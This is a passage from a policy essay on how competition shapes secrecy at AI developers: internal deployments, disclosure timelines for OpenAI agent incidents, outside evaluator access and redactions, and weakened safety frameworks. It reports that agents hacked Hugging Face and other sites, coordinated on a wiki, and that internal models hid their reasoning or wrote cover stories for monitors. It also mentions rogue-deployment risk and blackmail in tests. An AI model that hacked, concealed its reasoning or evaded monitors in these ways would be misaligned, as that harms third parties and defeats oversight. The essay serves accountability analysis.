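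The effect of competition on secrecy is easier to isolate among academic mathematicians, because they have no dangerous model to guard, little fear of lawsuits and no backlog of machine-made proofs. If they start hiding their ideas, fear of being scooped is the most likely reason. Willison quotes Terence Tao's warning, prompted by the Navier–Stokes dispute, that incentives may now favour "no longer sharing any promising research directions". Tao is well placed to judge, but he is only one observer, and nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians are sharing less. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working in private, so some of this caution predates the dispute.

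## What can outsiders learn about models and incidents kept inside the companies?

An AI company that keeps a model to itself can affect people who have never heard of it, whereas a mathematician who hides a half-finished proof mostly affects other mathematicians. The company's employees usually use the model long before the public can buy it, to write code, run experiments, produce training data and test other models. A model that pursues aims its developer did not intend could put a hidden weakness into that code, distort safety research or tamper with its successor's training data. Thieves could also steal the model, or an employee could misuse it.

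Internal use may also speed up AI research. Anthropic has said its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* If research sped up by the same factor, six months of internal use would bring two years of progress, though the real gain is surely much smaller because experiments take compute and time however fast people write code. Even a modest gain would widen the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about.

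Companies publish most of their test results when they release a model. If a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in July, outsiders wait six months for the system card, and by then the model may have written much of its successor's code. If the company never sells the model, it may never publish a card. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that the most capable of these models was a research prototype it never intended to release.

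In January 2025, before these incidents, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that an unreleased model can be dangerous. That April, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, developed the argument at length and described two main dangers. A company might use a misaligned model for AI research and lose control of it, or a small group might use AI to gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

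### Fifteen questions for developers

Stix and colleagues counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it. Charnock and colleagues think this definition is too narrow, because a model that customers can buy may also be writing the company's training code, with far more freedom and access than any customer would give it. They count any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the company's core systems.

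They propose 15 questions in four categories for developers to answer. The table gives one example from each category, with a reason a company might prefer not to answer it.

| Category | Example | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to models doing privileged work? | Rivals could work out its research strategy |
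| Usage | Do models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | A long time could alarm regulators and the public |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | An attacker, or the model itself, could exploit the answer |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access? | Weak rules would look bad |

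Charnock and colleagues prioritise four of the 15 questions because they think the answers would give outsiders a lot of information with little burden on the company. Developers would say which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures they use internally, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

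The last of these, the share of changes a company reviews, is the most useful because it is a number that can be compared from year to year. A company that reviewed 90 percent of changes last year and 30 percent this year would be relying much more on its models, even if the rest of its report sounded reassuring. But Charnock and colleagues think this figure may have to stay in private reports to regulators, since it could expose weak spots.

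Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. The second condition matters because OpenAI's mathematics model produced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight days after training began, so a purely quarterly report could have missed everything from the start of training to the proof. But the company would decide what counts as significant, and Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent changes might tempt developers to rush their reports or file them improperly.

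Charnock and colleagues collected examples of what developers already disclose, though they did not score companies as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex to debug the training of later versions of Codex, and has described how it monitors its coding agents for misalignment. Anthropic published test results for Mythos before releasing it, and said it spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. These disclosures are useful, but each company chose what to publish. Without a standard format, a reader cannot compare two companies or tell whether one has stopped reporting something awkward.

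Disclosure could also make a race worse. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving such figures to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. Confidentiality would protect the company, but it would not deter cheating in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, because rivals would learn nothing unless the regulator passed on at least a warning.

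### Do researchers expect the best models to stay inside?

The fullest evidence on what researchers expect comes from the interview study that found mixed motives for keeping models in-house. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

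Twenty of the 25 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully contribute to frontier AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it internal, and four expected them to release it. The other six thought it would depend on the company, or that companies would sell a weaker version and keep the full one. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. That prediction is broader, since a company can reserve more of its models and still release some, so the split among the 20 is the better guide to whether the public would get such a model.

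Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14 percent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used to report the split among the 20, and one researcher identified the common arguments without a second person checking them. The study is more useful as a record of the participants' reasons.

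Researchers saw competition as a reason both to withhold models and to release them. In 12 interviews, they suggested that companies would withhold a model to avoid helping rivals, the most common argument for secrecy. In 10, they argued that companies would have to release their best models to get revenue and investment. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because companies had to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. The possibility that secrets would leak anyway came up in three interviews.

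Events since then have partly supported both groups. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that do a great deal of AI research and programming, and both keep stronger ones to themselves. The need for revenue seems to force companies to release very good models, but not their best ones.

### What insiders and policy researchers report

By November 2026 some employees wanted to keep models internal for a different reason, because they thought releasing them was unsafe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the debate behind the Axios report that many staff no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Some want to restrict future frontier models to internal use, others want the companies to stop training new models entirely, and still others think the problems are fixable. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal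 models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

The account relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, most or all of them unnamed. That many people are unlikely to have all invented the same dispute. But they are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and the most worried employees are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. The article therefore supports the claim that a serious disagreement exists much better than it supports any estimate of how many employees are on each side.

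In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a model is too dangerous for customers because nobody can reliably control it, it may also be too dangerous to give access to the company's own code.

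Chan and Manning, of the think tank GovAI, had raised this concern at a briefing in Washington on September 29. According to Gioino, Chan said that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name one. Chan added that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have actually used the model. A system card could therefore describe the released product accurately but include little about how the company used the same model internally.

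The companies had already acknowledged part of what Chan and Manning said. OpenAI had said that it intentionally ran the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion without the safeguards it uses for deployed models. Anthropic had said something similar about tests in which Claude models hacked three companies. OpenAI said it left out the safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, which a company without competitors might also want to do.

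Both admissions are about tests of hacking, which are a special case. They do not show how often companies leave safeguards off when models do ordinary research or programming, and Chan gave no count.

### How long the public waited to hear about incidents

Several OpenAI incidents from the summer of 2026 have dates precise enough to compare. The table shows when OpenAI found out about each one and when outsiders did, but not how it happened.

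| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of trouble before the Hugging Face intrusion | Late May | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
| Agents' edits to a German programming wiki | May and June | Weeks before it acknowledged them | Late August, and widely by September 4 | Outside researchers |
| Breach of an Australian health statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 (the agency), September 24 (the public) | OpenAI, then Australia's prime minister |
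| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (whose models did it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The public learned about the Hugging Face intrusion fastest, largely because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was quick to disclose that its models were responsible. According to its technical report, it detected suspicious activity on July 19, contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and made its role public on July 21.

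The public learned only when the technical report came out on August 26 that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the intrusion, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, dates the first signs to late May. If OpenAI had published them in early June, other developers would have had more than a month to look for the same behaviour in their own models before the July intrusion. Constantin adds that European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames.

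Australia had to wait much longer. The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and held totals for health spending, not patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened, and the delay had three parts:

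- For up to 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the breach. Its security team had documented it by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and test runs.
- For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, at 2:42 in the morning.
- For 14 days, the Australian government knew and the public did not. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

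Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The criticism is fair for the middle 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach and could have telephoned the government. The first 54 days are worrying because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach and so could not have disclosed it. The Australian government was largely responsible for the last two weeks of the delay.

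Researchers disclosed the German wiki incident before OpenAI did. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents that appeared to be coordinating with one another. Two researchers found the edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI already knew about the incident but kept quiet for weeks, acknowledging it only after the researchers went public.

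Outsiders also learned of other developers' incidents in different ways. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their models. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways. On the same day, the research laboratory Transluce reported an unsuccessful attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack another American government website.

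### Is rivalry the reason for the silence?

Competition explains silence about capabilities better than silence about incidents. A rival could use the news that a company has started a large training run or found a new use for its models in research. It gains much less from learning that an agent edited a wiki. News of an incident can still drive away customers and investors, especially when they can turn to a rival. But even a company without rivals would have reason to fear embarrassment, lawsuits and new regulation. Australia's inquiry, for instance, was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

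OpenAI quickly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim already knew about and had reported to the police. It was slower to disclose the incidents involving the wiki and the Medicare portal, which nobody else seemed to have noticed. This timing fits a company that discloses incidents when it expects them to be discovered, but it also fits one that deals with the worst cases first, because the Hugging Face intrusion was by far the most serious of the three.

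Some disclosures had no obvious outside trigger. The day before its Hugging Face statement, OpenAI published an account of alignment problems in an internally deployed model, which had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. Mowshowitz praises the company for this in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment. Competition may even have made disclosure easier, because an admission harms a company less once its rivals have made similar ones.

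There are also good reasons to delay. Investigators need time to find out what happened, and a company that describes a software flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. OpenAI reported the flaws its models found in one widely used program to the program's maker. These reasons justify withholding technical details for a while, but they don't justify making a victim wait a month for an email, since the victim has to fix the security hole.

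### What outsiders still cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents there were. By late September, it had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing past activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The review began with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind it has found. The company publishes summaries of other cases without naming the victims, which spares them embarrassment but prevents journalists from asking them whether OpenAI's version is right.

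The strength of unreleased models is equally hard to judge. Mills's sources call them far more powerful than the public ones, and the mathematical results support this, at least in mathematics. No one has published a comparison showing whether their lead in hacking or AI research is three months or two years. Outsiders also don't know how much of the companies' training code people still read before it is used.

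Some disputes depend on technical facts that only the developer has. The Information reported that OpenAI had improved a model with a technique that may also have made its reasoning harder to see. Axios reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes this. The company says the model, GPT-6 Astra, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this. Customers can observe how much the model writes, but an outsider would need the training records to find out why it writes less.

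Outsiders can answer some of these questions if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator test their most capable internal models and see private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing, as it explains in its *Progress Report* (2026). It also said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is much better evidence than a company's own summary, but the assessment covered only four weeks and ended in mid-March, about two months before the first of OpenAI's summer incidents.

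Charnock and colleagues expect companies to report honestly even without such access, because a written record would count against them if the truth came out later. That deterrent works only if the truth can come out. Two researchers found the wiki edits because the agents had left them on a public website, and Hugging Face found an intruder on its own servers. If a model quietly weakened a safety test or altered its successor's training data, the traces would be on the developer's computers, where no outsider could come across them.

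## Do developers hold back safety research or restrict outside evaluators?

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can look for such traces, but can publish only what the company allows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

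Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared for their trade secrets. The companies worried most about "embedded" evaluators, who work on the premises and might carry what they learn to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would probably make evaluations worse. Staff may speak less frankly about a safety problem while a colleague listens, and so few people can do this work that barring them from working at two companies at once would make the companies harder to compare.

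The fear of leaks is reasonable, though. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. It believes they got nothing sensitive. To protect developers' secrets, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. These rules protect secrets without giving the company a say over the findings, but an evaluator could still take knowledge of a training method to a job elsewhere.

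Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays Reuters' finding that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, seems to be one of these new firms, since Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator only in September. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

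Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, as well as the conclusions themselves, so that outside scientists can read a report and form their own view. It is also hard to judge an evaluator who publishes only a conclusion, so a company could hire a friendly one without anybody noticing.

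Trade secrets cause the most trouble in outside evaluation. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. For example, knowing how much compute a company uses for each stage of training helps an evaluator estimate how fast its models will improve, but it also helps a rival decide where to use its own compute.

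### How good access can still mislead the public

Suppose evaluators with full access run ten evaluations, three of which turn out badly for the company, and the company withholds two of those three. Readers see eight reports, one of them unfavourable, so the apparent rate of bad results is 12.5 percent instead of 30 percent, even though every published report is accurate. Better access would not fix this, and if it helped evaluators find more problems, the company might withhold more.

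Letting the evaluators say that the company had withheld two reports would help a lot. Readers would then know that between one and three of the ten were unfavourable, and the company would not have to reveal any trade secrets.

Companies can also keep findings from being published without vetoing them. METR's spring assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the companies no right to approve the final report. But each company could withdraw without public disclosure at any point before it approved METR's use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out.

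METR openly acknowledges how much it depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These decisions are understandable, but customers who wanted to reward the most careful developer would need such comparisons.

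### What Anthropic redacted

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

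METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An outsider can't tell whether commercial or safety concerns mattered more, because withholding such information protects Anthropic's lead but may also improve safety, since a method that speeds up every developer leaves everyone less time to prepare.

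*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an Associated Press report in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but admitted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

The assessment also shows how a company's summary can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, and someone who read only that version could reasonably have imagined 1.5. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

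The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Unlike the withheld reports in the example above, the redactions left the alarming conclusion public, and Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the awkward gap between the public and private estimates. But they removed the means to check the conclusion, so readers who doubt that research has sped up this much, or suspect it has sped up more, have to take METR's word for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report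 at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

### Unfavourable reviews that did appear

Evaluators have published many unfavourable findings about the companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in October, with similar results.

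Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR listed ten reviews or tests of a single company's models, methods or safeguards. Seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. At least four contained a clearly unfavourable finding. METR (2025) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged the company's redactions justified on balance.

The list doesn't count evaluations that were never published, so it can't be used to estimate the true rate of bad results. It does show that the companies don't suppress everything unfavourable. None of the ten concerned Google or xAI, so the two companies that gave outside evaluators the most access received all of the criticism. This creates an awkward incentive, because a developer that gives outside evaluators no access may look better to a casual reader than one that lets METR publish the flaws it finds.

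### Do companies hoard their own safety research?

AI developers employ many safety researchers and own their findings. In 2025, a researcher introduced the term "safety hoarding" for a company's choice to keep important safety research to itself for commercial reasons. Other developers may then build stronger models without a safeguard the company has withheld, or waste months reinventing it.

The evidence that companies leave safety research unpublished is fairly good, but it comes mostly from individual accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that permission to publish had become harder to get over several years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered more freedom on the Superalignment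 team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024.

Two senior Anthropic researchers said, almost two years apart, that the company was generally willing to publish safety work, and one described a policy of doing so even when it hurt the business. But writing up a result takes time, and teams weigh that time against how useful the paper would be.

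A company might withhold safety research so that it can advertise safeguards no competitor has. It might be saving a good result for a time when the public cares more about safety, or hoping that regulators will one day require a technique that only it knows. The research might also reveal a problem that would embarrass the company or draw scrutiny from regulators.

The person who proposed these motives did so cautiously. Interviews with a few current and former employees can show that some research stays internal, but not why. Most of it probably stays internal for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time or results too minor for a paper. Holding a paper back for a better moment is also a poor plan, because the field moves fast and another team may publish the same idea first.

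Readers who discussed the argument online raised a stronger objection. A business customer will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but has little reason to pay extra because a supplier is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe. The catastrophe would hurt the customer just as much if another supplier caused it. If so, companies have little to gain by withholding research that only helps prevent catastrophes. One reply was that preventing catastrophes overlaps with preventing the failures customers care about. For example, a model that secretly takes computing power for its own purposes is a worrying sign for humanity and also raises the customer's bill.

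Fear of embarrassment may be the more important motive for holding back safety research. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to blackmail people in artificial test scenarios, and had sometimes contacted the authorities about apparent wrongdoing. Many news articles portrayed Claude as unusually sinister. Anthropic and others later found similar blackmail in tests of several competitors' models, so Anthropic had drawn bad publicity for a problem those competitors also had. A cautious communications department might prefer that another company publish such findings first.

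### The ChatGPT paper that DeepMind is said to have blocked

In an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind's publication embargo, a current employee said that DeepMind had stopped research showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, GPT-4 in particular. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, because releasing it might have looked like hostile tit-for-tat.

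Wanting an advantage over competitors would explain the first decision but not the second. A paper on ChatGPT's flaws would have embarrassed Google's main rival, so a company that only wanted an advantage would have published it. If the employee is right, DeepMind was worried about retaliation. Two companies that know each other's weaknesses can both protect their reputations by keeping quiet, which hurts their customers, who don't learn about the flaws.

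A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers about security vulnerabilities. The person said DeepMind routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company a chance to fix the flaw first. In 2023, for example, researchers from DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT would output pieces of its training data if a user told it to repeat a single word forever. They informed OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days and published in November.

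That example shows the policy was real in 2023, but the embargo came later, and the denial did not address the particular paper. The accusation comes from only one unnamed employee. Even if it is true, DeepMind could have told OpenAI about the flaws privately, which would have protected ChatGPT's users and left only the developers of similar models without the warning.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

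In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on safety testing even though they compete. Each gave the other access to its public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3.

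Each company reported some results that favored the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes. Customers could learn from these results about weaknesses that each company had little reason to advertise in its own models.

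Competition still limited the exercise. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The tests covered only publicly available models, so they revealed nothing about internal ones. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a deal the companies came close to making, so the practice does not seem to have become routine.

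Rivals more often learn from what the others publish. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports to see how competitors train and monitor their models. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult, and attempts to organise them have not gone well. METR's 2026 reports on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI can help other developers check their own monitors for similar weaknesses. Cotra complains that the companies' own documents rarely contain enough detail for a rival to copy a safeguard. METR also left out some detail when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, describing its methods but withholding its prompts and code.

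### When a developer gains by sharing safety work

A developer can suffer from a rival's accident. Customers may lose trust in AI generally, legislators may restrict every company, and a big enough disaster would hurt everyone. A developer can therefore protect itself by sharing safeguards with rivals.

Suppose a company has found a better way to catch a model deceiving its monitors. Keeping the method secret would bring in $50 million in extra profit this year from cautious customers. Sharing it would lower the chance of a serious accident at a rival from 3 percent to 2 percent. If such an accident would cost the company $10 billion, sharing is worth $100 million on average and is more profitable than secrecy. If the rival's frightened customers would switch to the company, reducing its loss to $2 billion, sharing is worth only $20 million and secrecy is more profitable. The company might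 still publish out of conscience, or because its researchers want the credit.

The rest of the world would prefer publication in both cases. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth $10 billion on average. By not publishing, the company would deprive everyone of that benefit for a net gain of $30 million.

Customers do pay for safety in self-driving cars. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed employees of companies that develop these cars in 2025, and found that the companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company that learns how to prevent crashes can sell a better car, which gives it a reason to keep that knowledge from competitors. AI developers might also withhold safety knowledge if buyers demanded safer products, even though that demand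 would push each company to be more careful.

Companies have the most reason to keep a safety method secret when it also makes their models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people would pay for. Research on "scalable oversight", or how people can supervise AI more capable than they are, could also serve both purposes, because a company that can reliably judge difficult work can train its models to do more of it. If keeping such a method secret extended a lead worth $500 million a month, the $100 million benefit of sharing it would be small by comparison.

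## Has competition weakened developers' safety practices?

A safety framework is a developer's published rules about which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI. Companies write these rules themselves and can change them, but old versions usually stay online, so anyone can compare a company's earlier and later promises.

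Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all written that their precautions may depend on what other developers do.

| Framework | What may happen if rivals take fewer precautions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its rules, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones |
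| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google might not adopt some of the protections in its own framework |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI might lower its safeguards, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic starts with weaker promises, and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a significant lead |

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability in biology could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

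If a rival releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards could achieve less once another developer's careless release had made the world more dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

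The conditions are fairly strict, but the one about overall risk doesn't account for small increases from several companies adding up. Suppose a careless rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 to 3 percent, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.2 points. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. But if five companies reasoned the same way and each added 0.2 points, they would together add 1 point, half as much as the rival did.

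The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, so it is not evidence that the company has done so.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not protect a model properly, even by temporary means, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

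The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the company's earlier commitments with two lists. One contains safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Protection against the theft of a model by a powerful state, for example, moved from Anthropic's own commitments to the industry list.

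Anthropic's main reason for weakening its promise is a collective action problem. If careful companies paused and others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It acted because of competition it expected, and did not point to any rival that had forced the change.

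Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the protections it had promised might be impossible for one company to provide. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Slower development would have eased that problem, so competition may have contributed to it indirectly.

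The old policy was also about to become harder to follow. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the policy required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had made the risks acceptable. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. A company without rivals might also have wanted to escape a rule that was about to apply. But Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for its later models, so it was not avoiding the subject altogether.

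Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and tightened other rules at the same time. It now publishes a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, which must cover internal models that pose significant extra risks. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, the power to ask for outside reviews of these reports. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, but came to think that admitting the limits of a promise is better than leaving one in place that the company would not follow. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

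Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model that it cannot show to be safe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise also applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. This condition will rarely be met, since the best closed models have recently overtaken one another within weeks.

Secrecy makes such conditional promises harder to use. Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether its conditions apply, because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models or all of their safeguards. Its stronger promises may therefore never take effect, even if its rivals are being careful. Under OpenAI's clause, the same uncertainty helps safety, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before lowering its own safeguards.

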